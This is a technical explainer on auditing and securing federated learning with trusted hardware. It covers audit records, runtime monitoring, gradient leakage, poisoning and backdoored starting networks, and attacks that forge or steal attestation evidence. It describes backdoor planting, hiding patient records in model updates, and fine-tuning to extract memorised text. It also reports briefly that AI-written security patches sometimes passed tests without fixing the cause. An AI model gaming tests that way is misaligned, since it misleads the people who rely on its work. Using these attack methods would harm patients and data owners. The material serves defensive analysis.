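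Takagi and Hasegawa calculated how many auditors this takes for 10 million phones and 10,000 rounds. If the attacker controls 10 percent of the phones and another 10 percent of auditors drop out, 129 auditors per round are enough. The chance that an attack succeeds at any time during the training run is then at most one in 100 million, and so is the chance that missing auditors interrupt the run. That makes 1.29 million audits, so a phone would have about a one-in-eight chance of doing one. The number of auditors needed rises quickly when fewer phones are available, because fake phones then make up a larger part of the pool.

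The enclave's audit code is about 700 lines long, not counting libraries and the code that adds up the updates. Takagi and Hasegawa compare this with 1,100 lines for ROTE and 2,300 for Nimble, two systems that protect their memory by keeping copies on several machines, and less code is easier to check. Takagi and Hasegawa's system can also recover after its only server crashes, whereas Google's key service loses its keys if most of its machines fail together.

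The team built the enclave and measured its messages, but they calculated the number of auditors rather than testing it with real phones. The result also depends on a trusted registry keeping fake phones below the assumed 10 percent, which may be hard to arrange for a free app.

To add these audits to its new system, Google would have to call some phones back during the run, because the phones finish their part before training starts. The audits also confirm only that one copy of the approved code is running with the right history, so someone still has to read the code.

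## Recording what ran in each training round

Suppose the company publishes its network, and each hospital agrees to add privacy noise to its update before sending it. All the machines pass their checks at launch. A year later, a regulator asks whether hospital B really added the noise in round 7, and whether it trained on the same records throughout. The regulator can't answer either question from the launch evidence, which identifies the software a machine loaded but not what the machine did afterwards. The evidence usually doesn't cover the dataset either, which may not be on the machine yet at launch.

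The regulator could repeat the training, but that takes as much computation as the original run, and two honest runs can produce different models. In practice, people take such claims on trust. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe their training data and how they filtered it, but *ExclaveFL* points out that these descriptions come without proof. In federated learning, people have to trust every site. A site may depart from the agreed procedure because of a bug or a wrong setting, or to save money by training on only part of its data.

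The ExclaveFL system produces a signed record for every step of every round. It comes from the same four researchers as the 2024 design with dataset commitments. They renamed it VerifiableFL for a while, then restored the original name in the November 2026 version.

### An environment without software secrets

Many attested systems depend on a secret in the TEE's memory. When hospital B's machine connects to the aggregator, software in the TEE creates a key for the connection, and the hardware attests to that key. The aggregator then accepts whatever arrives over the connection. The hospital's administrator can't change the code in the TEE, but may be able to work out the key through a side channel, for example by timing memory accesses. The administrator could then use the key on another computer to send any update, and the aggregator would accept it as coming from the attested machine.

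ExclaveFL runs its tasks in exclaves, which are execution environments that protect the integrity of code and data but hold no software secrets. The host can't alter anything inside an exclave, but the design assumes that the host can read everything. The only secret is the key that signs attestation reports, and a separate security processor on the chip keeps it inaccessible to all software on the main processor. Someone who reads an exclave's entire memory can therefore see the model and the data but can't forge a record.

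That signing key therefore has to stay secret, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that breaks this secrecy on one generation of AMD chips.

The memory protection has to hold as well. AMD's chips keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) traces what happens when a host tries to replace a page behind a virtual machine's back:

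1. The virtual machine stores data at address A, which corresponds to physical page X.
2. The host registers another page, Y, for the same machine and address, and redirects A to it. The new entry in the table lacks the mark that the virtual machine sets when it accepts a page.
3. The virtual machine reads address A. The hardware finds no mark and raises an exception instead of returning the contents of Y.
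4. The virtual machine knows that it had already accepted a page at A, so it can conclude that the host interfered, and it should stop.

### One round as six records

ExclaveFL divides training into tasks and runs each one in its own exclave. When a task finishes, the exclave hashes the inputs and outputs, and the security processor signs these hashes together with the hash of the code. The result is called an exclave data record.

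The table shows round 7 with hospitals A and B. Real hashes have 64 hexadecimal digits, so these two-digit ones are only for illustration.

| Record | Task | Code | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital A trains | 11 | 5c (shared model), d1 (A's dataset) | 7a |
| 2 | Hospital A adds noise | 22 | 7a | e3 |
| 3 | Hospital B trains | 11 | 5c (shared model), d2 (B's dataset) | 19 |
| 4 | Hospital B adds noise | 22 | 19 | 4b |
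| 5 | The aggregator averages | 33 | e3, 4b | c8 |
| 6 | The aggregator updates the shared model | 44 | c8, 5c | 60 |

Anyone can link the records by looking for equal hashes. Record 1 produces 7a and record 2 uses it, so the noise program must have received exactly the model that hospital A trained. The last record of round 6 produced 5c, and the training records of round 8 should start from 60. Formally, the links are

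$$E = \{(v_y, v_x) : \text{in}(v_y) \cap \text{out}(v_x) \neq \varnothing\}$$

so a link leads from record $v_y$ back to record $v_x$ whenever an input of $v_y$ has the same hash as an output of $v_x$. Together, the records and links form a graph that leads from the finished model back through every round to the datasets.

One of the hospitals, a later buyer of the model or a regulator can audit this graph. The auditor first discards any record whose signature doesn't trace back to the chip maker. They never need the patient records, because the graph contains only hashes.

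The rest of the software can run outside the exclaves. ExclaveFL uses NVIDIA's FLARE to schedule tasks and transfer models, but nobody has to trust FLARE, because the hashes no longer match if it changes a model in transit. Nobody has to trust the server that stores the records either, since an altered record fails the signature check and a missing one leaves a gap in the graph.

The hashes d1 and d2 are dataset commitments like those in the 2024 design. Each combines the root hash of the hospital's dm-verity disk with a random number so that outsiders can't test guesses about the contents. The record of every round now includes the commitment, so an auditor can tell whether the dataset ever changed.

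### How an auditor finds a deviation

Each kind of cheating changes the records in its own way:

| What happened in round 7 | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Hospital A skipped the noise | Record 2 is missing, and record 5 has 7a as an input instead of e3 |
| The aggregator dropped A's update | Record 5 has 4b as its only input, and no record uses e3 |
| Hospital B swapped its dataset | Record 3 has a new hash where earlier rounds had d2 |
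| Hospital B altered the training code | Record 3 has a code hash that isn't on the approved list |
| Someone changed A's update in transit | Record 5 has an input that no record produced |
| The aggregator sent the hospitals different models | Records 1 and 3 start from different hashes |

The last of these matters for privacy because a malicious aggregator can send one hospital a specially prepared model to learn more about its records.

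A skipped noise step and a dropped update are harder to notice than the other deviations, because the remaining records still connect. The auditor has to know what a complete round looks like, so the participants should agree in advance on the list of sites, the tasks in each round and the approved code. Even then, the graph shows only that hospital A's update went unused. The aggregator may have dropped it deliberately, or A's connection may have failed after A added the noise.

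The hospitals can also record how they prepared their data. Suppose they agree to run a program that removes patients' names from doctors' notes. The program runs in its own exclave, and its record lists the raw dataset as the input and the cleaned one as the output. If hospital B's cleaning record lists d2 as the output, the auditor knows that B trained on the cleaned notes. The auditor still has to read the program's source code to judge how well it removes names.

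A record proves only that the stated code ran at least once with these inputs and this output. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the records, so hospital B could train 50 times, keep the result that suits it best and discard the other 49 records, and the graph would still look complete. It could select favourable noise in the same way. *SoK* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 systems for verifiable federated learning, mentions two remedies for manipulated noise. Participants can commit to their random seeds beforehand, or use random functions whose results others can check. ExclaveFL could record a committed seed as another input.

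### What the records cost

The team tested ExclaveFL on Microsoft's Azure cloud with one aggregator and four sites. They trained six models for ten rounds each, and the sites added noise after every round. The table shows how much training throughput fell compared with the same job on unprotected virtual machines. For comparison, the team also ran FLARE in ordinary confidential virtual machines, without records of individual tasks.

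| Model | Task | Confidential virtual machines | ExclaveFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | Predicting text, on GPUs | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | Predicting text, on GPUs | About 4% | Under 10% |
| MobileBERT | Finding disease names | 4% | 5% |
| BERT | Finding disease names | 4% | 8% |
| VGG9 | Classifying small images | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet | Classifying small images | 7% | 11% |

All of these models are small by current standards. The largest, GPT-2, has 124 million parameters.

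Very little of the slowdown comes from making the records. Signing one takes 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data takes about 0.7 seconds. The GPT-2 run took 1,176 seconds longer than the unprotected run. Scheduling tasks and sending the model between machines took 697 of those seconds, because each task has its own virtual machine. Training took an extra 272 seconds, or about 27 seconds per round. The 866 seconds per round listed for training in Rizzini and colleagues' overhead table is the total training time, not just the time ExclaveFL added.

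The percentages also exclude the cost of the extra machines. The test used 15 confidential virtual machines, while the comparison used only five ordinary ones. For three hospitals, that cost may matter more than a 10 percent slowdown.

Reading from the integrity-checked disk was 62 percent slower than reading from an ordinary disk in an unprotected machine. The training results already include this slowdown, but a job that reads large scans and does little computation on each one could be slowed more. Removing abusive language from the text data took 257 seconds per site, which would add about 2 percent to the length of the GPT-2 run.

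Auditing takes little time or storage. For 100 sites and 1,000 rounds, an ordinary machine with four processors checked all the signatures and built the graph in 19 seconds, and the records took up 162 megabytes. With two records per site and two for the aggregator in each round, as in the example above, that would be 202,000 records of about 800 bytes each. However, the team generated these records artificially, and the largest federation they trained had four sites. Going from one site to four increased GPT-2's throughput by a factor of 3.8, compared with 3.9 without protection.

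Zero-knowledge proofs could show without trusted hardware that training was correct, but they are far slower. Rizzini and colleagues cite 6 to 22 minutes to prove a single training step on a medium-sized image network. A hospital with 300 records takes 150 steps in one round, which would take 15 to 55 hours to prove at that speed.

### What stands in the way

Rizzini and colleagues call ExclaveFL the most complete architecture in their review, but no commercially available chip supports exclaves yet. A confidential virtual machine on an AMD chip protects its requests to the security processor with keys in its own memory, but an exclave must not have software secrets like these. The design replaces the keys with a page of memory that only the exclave and the security processor can access. AMD's firmware already has a similar page, but the processor can write to it only while the machine is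 starting. AMD would have to make the change, because the firmware is proprietary.

The team therefore used a virtual TPM, a program that imitates a security chip. It runs in the same virtual machine as the task but at a higher privilege level, so the task can't interfere with it. The signing key in this tested version could still leak, because it is in ordinary protected memory and the virtual TPM shares the main processor's caches with programs that an attacker may control. Stealing it would be harder than stealing a key from the task itself, though. The timings should carry over to real exclaves, since AMD's security processor took less than 7 milliseconds to produce a signed report.

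ExclaveFL doesn't guarantee that the model stays hidden from the sites, because an exclave's safety doesn't depend on secrecy. It assumes that everyone will eventually receive the model. A company that wants to keep its model secret would still need ordinary TEEs and would have to trust them not to leak it.

The operator of the aggregator may also be able to read the updates, so the hospitals have to add noise before sending them. On the New York farms, adding noise at each site reduced accuracy much more than adding it in an attested aggregator. The hospitals could also use secure aggregation, which the ExclaveFL team considers compatible with its design.

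An audit also can't undo a deviation. By the time the auditor finds that hospital B skipped the noise, its unprotected update has left the hospital and is part of the model. The federation should decide beforehand whether it will discard such a model or return to the last good round. It could also audit after every round, since checking ten rounds with ten sites took 29 milliseconds. A participant can still make an audit fail by withholding its records. And if a hospital poisons its dataset before training begins, its commitment to the false data will still be valid.

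### Watching the training program while it runs

ExclaveFL's code hash, like a launch measurement, covers the program only as loaded, so it doesn't reveal an attack that redirects the program while it runs. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe Sentinel, a system that looks for such attacks. They designed it for military equipment and other devices that an enemy might hack during training.

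The developer first adds monitoring instructions to the training code. While the code runs, a recorder in the device's TEE keeps track of two things:

- **The path through the program**, meaning which functions it calls, which branches it takes and where it returns.
- **The important variables.** The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset must stay fixed during training. The weights, gradients and error may change, but only in the proper way. For example, only the optimiser, the part of the program that applies the gradients, may change the weights.

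At the end of the round, the TEE signs these observations together with the update and a fresh nonce from the server. The server compares the observations with what the program should have done and keeps any update that fails this check out of the model, whereas ExclaveFL's auditor finds bad updates later. The training runs outside the TEE, so a small TEE such as Arm's TrustZone is enough.

Many other defences look for updates that differ from the rest. They have trouble when honest sites have very different data. A children's hospital, for example, may send an unusual update because its patients differ from those at other sites. Sentinel checks how a site produced its update, so it doesn't penalize one for having unusual data.

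Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated sites over 30 rounds, using pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Some sites switched to a malicious optimiser or replaced the finished update to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contains a certain pattern. The backdoor never worked with Sentinel. With plain averaging, it worked on 8 to 71 percent of pictures with the pattern, depending on the setting. It worked on up to 50 percent with FLTrust, a statistical defence, and on at least 98 percent with Krum, another statistical defence, which the attacks were designed to fool.

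That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because both attacks break exactly the rules that Sentinel monitors. Once Sentinel had recognised them, no malicious update was left to plant the backdoor. The test doesn't show how Sentinel would do against an attacker who runs the program correctly on false data.

Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel also achieved the highest accuracy in a second set of attacks, which tried only to make the model worse, but their results don't fully support this. When the photographs were spread evenly across the sites, several statistical defences scored one or two percentage points higher. The table also lists accuracies of 88.5 and 84 percent for Krum on the photographs, which may be mistakes because no other defence exceeded 69 percent.

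In the team's tests on Raspberry Pi 5 computers, training took 9 to 20 percent longer and memory use rose by less than 1 percent. The server took 2 to 6 milliseconds to check each report. The largest reports, for 256 pictures, were 119 kilobytes, and report size grew roughly in proportion to the number of pictures. If that continued, hospital A's 300 records, each used five times per round, would produce about 700 kilobytes per round with the same model.

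Sentinel would suit the three hospitals less well than these overheads suggest. It trusts the privileged software that enforces the monitoring, which the administrator at hospital B may control. ExclaveFL, by contrast, assumes that a dishonest participant controls the operating system and the hypervisor. Sentinel also trusts the server completely, so it can't reveal that the server dropped an update.

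A federation could in principle run monitoring like Sentinel's inside an exclave, which would protect the monitoring from the administrator. The monitoring would detect a hijacked program, but the federation would still need the records, because a program can follow the same path with two different datasets and produce two different models.

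## What approved code can still leak or get wrong

Attestation shows hospital A that its machine is running the code it approved, but not that the code does only what the hospital and the company both want. If the approved script hides each patient's age in the last digits of the update, the measurements from all three hospitals still match because they all run the same script.

### When the company keeps its code secret

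A hospital that can read the source code might find such a line. But the company may consider its training code as valuable as its network and withhold it. Hospital A then receives a reference value, and later matching evidence, for a program it has never read. It knows that nobody swapped the program, but not what the program does with the hospital's records. It also can't rebuild the image without the source.

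Both sides can agree on an auditor, who reads the source under a confidentiality agreement, builds the image and signs its measurement. The hospitals then depend on the auditor's skill and independence, and every new version needs another audit.

*Proving Attributes about Confidential Compute Services with Validation and Endorsement Services* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara, SysTEX 2025) proposes endorsement services to automate part of this work. Each service runs in a TEE, checks one attribute of a program and signs the result. One might confirm which source and build tools produced a hash, and another that the program has restricted network access. The hospital gets a readable statement with the hash. A root service certifies the others, much as certificate authorities do for websites, so everyone has to trust its operator. The paper leaves building and testing the system to future work.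 None of its example services would detect a script that hides records in an update.

The company could also publish a wrapper, a small open program that runs the secret code without access to a network, disk or log and lets out only an update of the agreed size. But the secret code could still hide records in the update. An update with a million 32-bit weights takes up 4 megabytes. If hospital A has 300 records of 100 32-bit numbers each, they take up only 120 kilobytes. The code could fit all of them in the last bit of each weight, 125 kilobytes in total, without noticeably affecting accuracy. If an attested aggregator averages the updates of three hospitals before the company sees them, the code could reserve a third of the weights for each hospital and use a few more bits of each weight.

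It's safer to put the training procedure in the open wrapper too, and keep only the network secret. The company then can't program the update to contain copied records, although it can still choose starting weights that make a correctly computed update reveal more about the records.

A fourth option is an open program that loads secret logic to process one person's data at a time, as Google's published training program for Gboard can. If the hospitals' version limits each patient's effect on a total and adds noise, even malicious logic reveals little about any one patient, but it can still reveal facts about the hospital. For example, if it returns 1 for every patient who died after surgery and 0 for everyone else, the noisy total gives a fair estimate of the hospital's death rate. The noise also harms a model trained on 300 patients more than one trained on millions of phones, because the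 same amount of noise is larger relative to the total.

### Rebuilding records from an honest update

Code that copies nothing can leak too, because every update depends on the records behind it. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi uses the first layer of the network, where each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If just one patient in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient for each weight is the patient's value $x$ times some factor $c$, and the gradient for the bias is $c$ alone. Dividing one by the other gives the patient's value:

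$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b} = \frac{c\,x}{c} = x$$

Suppose a neuron responds to only one patient, and its gradients are 40 for the age weight, 30 for the pulse weight and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the first two by the third gives the patient's age, 80, and pulse, 60. A second neuron responds to this patient and one other, and its gradients are 25, 24 and 0.35. The attacker runs the first patient through a copy of the model and finds that this patient contributed 20, 15 and 0.25. Subtracting leaves 5, 9 and 0.1, so the other patient is 50 with a pulse of 90. Each recovered record can expose others in the same way. The attacker also needs each patient's outcome for the subtraction, and finds it by trying every possible outcome until the numbers fit.

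Unusual records tend to leak first, because they activate neurons that few other records do. In a hospital, these may well be the records of patients with rare conditions, who are also the easiest to identify.

An attacker who only watches recovers a much smaller share of large batches. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, such an attacker recovered 95 percent of a batch of 128 but 18 percent of a batch of 256. An attacker who set the network's biases beforehand recovered 98 percent of a batch of 300. The company supplies the starting network, so it could set the biases this way without changing the measurement, because the hospitals' machines would load the network as ordinary data.

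Averaging may not prevent this. If three hospitals each send one gradient computed from 100 records, the average equals the gradient of one batch of 300, so the same method should work on it, though the attacker wouldn't know which hospital a record came from. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested only a small, untrained network, and they haven't yet extended the attack to updates from many local steps.

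A malicious server can also attack secure aggregation by giving each participant a differently configured model. *ARES* (2026) describes one such attack, LOKI, which keeps the participants' gradients from mixing in the total. Attestation can prevent this attack if the approved aggregator program sends every participant the same model.

### Finished models that remember their training data

Language models can repeat parts of their training data, which in a federation may expose one participant's text to another. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often this happened. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model trained on dialogue, the memorisation rate was 3.2 percent within a participant's own data and 2.3 percent between participants. None of the memorised text was word for word, and most was paraphrased, so a filter that looks for exact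 copies would have missed it. Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, showed no memorisation on classification.

That last result is mildly reassuring for the three hospitals, because a readmission model returns a risk estimate rather than text. But someone may still be able to infer from its predictions whether a particular patient was in the training data.

A model trained on doctors' notes would be riskier. In *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), the attacker had the beginnings of the training texts and asked the model to continue them. After ten rounds of federated training, the model's continuations were noticeably closer to the real texts than an untrained model's, though the leak was partial. A person who knows a patient's name and the usual opening of a discharge letter could try the same attack.

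Testing the finished model with ordinary prompts can underestimate how much training data it can leak. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT (training it further on new data) made it output pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it in the same way.

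### What the usual protections limit

Secure aggregation, differential privacy and control over the finished model address different leaks:

| Possible leak | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy | Control over who gets the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's update | Hides the update but not the total | Limits what it reveals if the hospital adds the noise before sending | No effect |
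| Patients' data in the finished model | No effect | Limits what the model reveals about one patient | Limits who can look for them |
| Facts about a whole hospital | Mixes them with the other hospitals' | Little effect if the limit covers only one patient | Limits who can look for them |
| Records that malicious code hides in the update | They can survive in the total | Limits them if trusted code adds the noise afterwards | Keeps them from people who can't get the weights |

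Guo and colleagues note that even if the finished model stays in a TEE, people who can query it may try to reconstruct data from its answers.

With differential privacy, the hospitals need to check whether the program limits the influence of each patient or only of each record. The difference matters for readmissions because the same patient appears several times. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the zCDP budget is 0.125 for a record that can change a total by 1. A patient with five admissions can change the total by 5, so that patient's budget is 5²/8 = 3.125, or 25 times as high. The program should group each patient's records before it limits their influence.

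### Poisoned data and backdoored starting models

False records pass every attestation check and can give a hospital more influence. Federated averaging weights each hospital by its number of records, so if hospital A has 300 and hospital B has 100, B gets a quarter of the total weight. If B adds 500 invented patient records, its share rises to two thirds.

The starting network can also contain a backdoor. For example, it might predict a low risk whenever a rare medication code appears. If no hospital has a patient with that code, training is unlikely to change this response, and the model's accuracy looks normal. The company may not know about the backdoor if it built on someone else's network. A commitment to the starting network proves that every hospital got the same one, but not that it is free of backdoors.

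Attestation can enforce defences against both problems, but it can't make those defences accurate. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a job requires every site to resample and reweight its data to reduce bias, and no site can skip this step or change its settings without being detected. ExclaveFL's records can also prove that a site ran an agreed data-cleaning program.

| Defence | What attestation can establish | What remains uncertain |
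|---|---|---|
| Range and duplicate checks on records | Every site ran the agreed checks | Whether plausible false records got through |
| Size limit on updates | Every update stayed within the limit | Whether small changes add up to a backdoor |
| Filter for unusual updates | The aggregator applied it to every update | Whether it missed an attack or dropped an honest hospital |
| Backdoor test on the starting network | The test ran on the network that the sites loaded | Whether the test included the right trigger |

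A limit on update size restricts how far one hospital can move the model in each round, but these movements can add up. If three hospitals count equally and each update has a maximum length of 1, hospital B can move the model a distance of at most 1/3 in one round. Over thirty rounds, it can move the model a distance of 10 if it always pushes in the same direction.

### Bugs and malicious libraries

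Approved code can also fail by accident. NVIDIA relies on pre-approved, certified training code in FLARE but warns that a TEE can't stop a leak if an attacker compromises the program inside it through a bug, a backdoor or a malicious update.

The files a program reads are a likely route for an attack. Suppose certain malformed files trigger a memory error in the library that opens medical scans. Hospital B could put such a file on its data disk, take control of the training program and read the company's model. A malicious library could do the same without a special file, because it usually runs with the same access as the rest of the training code. Including fewer libraries in the software image leaves the hospitals less code to review.

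Security fixes need review too, especially now that AI writes many of them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws. Few patches closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Some passed the tests without fixing the cause. Stronger models released since then may fail less often, but a patched image is still new code with a new measurement.

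### What a proof adds to a hash

A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many varied inputs to find crashes but cover only the inputs tested. Claude proved that the test programs would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes.

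EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and took a few weeks. Claude also found and patched bugs during the work. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked every proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because the checker is small and rejects invalid proofs, however the AI came up with them.

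A proof like this about the scan library would protect against hospital B's malformed file, as long as the training program uses the library as the proof assumes. So far, the published proofs cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, under a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory, whereas FLARE's on-premises machines use AMD's x86 processors. Compiling the same library for x86 produces a different program, which the proof doesn't cover.

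That gap is closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover an x86 Linux program from start to finish. A full training system, with Python, many threads and a GPU, is still much larger than these programs.

The hash identifies the program, and the proof establishes a property of its behavior. If the proof is about the exact compiled file that the measurement covers, hospital A can conclude that the program on its machine has that property without trusting the compiler or rebuilding the file from source.

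Proofs could also help when the code is secret. A proof checker in an attested TEE could take the company's secret program and its proof, check that the proof holds for the program, and sign a statement containing the program's hash and the proved property. The hospital could then read the property without seeing the program. This would be a stronger endorsement than an auditor's opinion, provided the property is the one the hospital needs.

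A program can copy patient records into the update without ever crashing, so checking for crashes is not enough. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. For example, a programmer might pass a standard deviation of 2 to a noise function that expects a variance of 4. The program would run normally but add noise with half the intended variance, doubling the privacy budget from 0.125 to 0.25.

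For the hospitals, a useful property to prove would be that the program limits each patient's influence, adds noise of the agreed variance and sends out nothing else. Someone has to specify this property precisely, because a careless specification can make the proof worthless. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

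Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an earlier method for generating verified programs with AI. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs on one set of coding tasks, but about 95 percent of the accepted programs had no stated condition for their result. Only 1.9 percent had a condition tied to a separate specification. The accepted programs weren't necessarily wrong, and conditions written directly into a program can be meaningful. Even in the team's own system, which requires a condition tied to a separate specification, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

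Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to say which properties they proved about which program instead of calling software "formally verified". The proofs also depend on models of the processor and of Linux, which have to be right.

### A review list for a hospital

A hospital that receives an image for approval can work through these points:

1. List everything that leaves the machine, including updates, logs, error messages and saved models, and find out who receives each item. Refuse any output without a clear purpose.
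2. Confirm that the measurement covers the training script, libraries and settings, and get the same value from an independent build.
3. Read the training code. If the company keeps it secret, find out who has read it, which version they read and who paid them. If nobody outside the company has, insist on an open wrapper that computes the update itself and adds noise.
4. Check whether the program can load more code from a model file, a settings file or the data disk.
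5. Ask who can see a single hospital's update, how many records and training steps go into it, and how many hospitals must take part in a round.
6. Recalculate the privacy limit for a patient with several admissions, over all rounds and all released models.
7. Find out where the starting network came from. Look for unusual biases in its first layer, and test it on patients with rare codes.
8. Add some invented patients to a trial run and see whether the agreed data checks catch them.
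9. List the libraries that open outside files, along with their exact versions and known flaws. For any library with a proof, check the property, the processor, the maximum input size and the hash of the compiled file.
10. Agree on who gets the finished model and whether they get the weights or only answers. Before release, test it for memorised records, both as it is and after fine-tuning.
11. Approve only this measurement. Review the changes in any later version, even if the company describes it as a security fix.

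## Attacks that forge, steal or divert the evidence

Hospital B's machine can leak the company's network even while running harmless, approved code if its chip's protections fail. Attestation works only if the chip keeps a virtual machine's memory secret and signs only true reports, and if the connection ends at the machine the report describes. Researchers broke all three of these assumptions in 2025 and 2026.

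An attacker who can read a machine's memory gets the model or the records on that machine. One who can forge a report gets whatever the key broker would send to an approved machine, and one who diverts a connection receives data meant for a different machine.

The table lists the main attacks on the chips themselves. Some need control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts a server. Others need an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between the processor and a memory module.

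| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Chips | Loss | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Protected data, including a disk key | Microcode dated August; platform firmware planned for November |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and 4 | Secrecy and integrity of memory; truth of reports | SEV firmware dated August; platform firmware planned for December |
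| Theft of the root secret (May 2026) | Hypervisor and host firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | Truth of reports, for any firmware version | AMD sees no need for action |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | SGX memory; truth of AMD reports | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Interposer | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Secrecy of memory; on TDX, also the key behind the reports | Physical attacks are out of scope |
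| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit to install an interposer, plus hypervisor and BIOS | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Integrity of memory; on TDX, also secrecy and truth of reports | Both makers knew before publication; both had ruled earlier interposer attacks out of scope |

### Reading protected memory

Skyfall lets a host recover data from inside an AMD processor. The researchers' page, *SKYFALL*, lists the state of confidential virtual machines among the data exposed. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had changed the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor, but they say a real attacker wouldn't need this change.

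This could defeat the key broker in FLARE. Trustee does not send the disk key to hospital B's administrator, but the approved machine has to use the key in its own processor, and the administrator controls the hypervisor. If the administrator obtained the key, they could decrypt the disk file and read the training code, along with the company's network if it is on that disk.

The 2025 memory attacks need hardware. Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, worked only on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost at under $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the WireTap approach to DDR5, using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000.

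On AMD chips, TEE.fail gets around ciphertext hiding, an option that stops the host from reading memory even in encrypted form. On Intel TDX, it extracts the key that certifies a machine's reports, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's TEEs hold their attestation key in main memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can also forge evidence.

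These chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. A software update can't change this. Sakurai says a fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware, and that waiting for one isn't realistic as of 2026.

### Signing false reports

*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that lets a host read and change a virtual machine's memory or obtain valid reports that describe the wrong software. The team calls the attack software-only because nobody has to physically tamper with the chip or the memory. It needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which training servers often have.

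In one test, the team turned on debugging in a virtual machine that forbade it, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. A key broker that refuses machines with debugging on could therefore approve hospital B's machine just before the host switches debugging on. In another test, a malicious virtual machine produced reports that described a harmless one. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. The team tested only one chip, an EPYC 9135, and had no setup for changing the BIOS on older generations.

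*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that the BIOS and the hypervisor, both of which AMD's threat model treats as hostile, can reconfigure the links between parts of the chip, which AMD's security processor relies on. The ETH Zurich group's site lists four such attacks: Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that the first can forge attestation reports using software alone. AMD patched Fabricked for Zen 3 to Zen 5, according to Tom's Hardware, but Mior is a separate flaw. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), affected every AMD processor that supported SEV-SNP. The ETH Zurich group considers the links too complex to test exhaustively, so a federation that uses AMD chips should plan for another flaw like these.

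*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a narrower but more lasting attack. It extracts the root secret from which EPYC Milan chips, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their signing keys. The attacker must fully control the host and be able to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do through the server's remote management controller.

AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that was already public. This isn't very reassuring, since the researchers carried out the whole attack chain on a real server. The earlier flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture. A company that wants to keep its model secret should not send it to Milan machines.

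Switching to Intel wouldn't solve the problem. The DDRop attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*) lets an attacker give their own TDX machine the launch measurement of approved software. This works in both of TDX's memory-protection modes, whereas reading another machine's memory works only in the less strict default mode. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, also reports critical flaws in TDX software in November, in a batch of more than 200 vulnerabilities from Intel and AMD.

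### When the data owner hosts the machine

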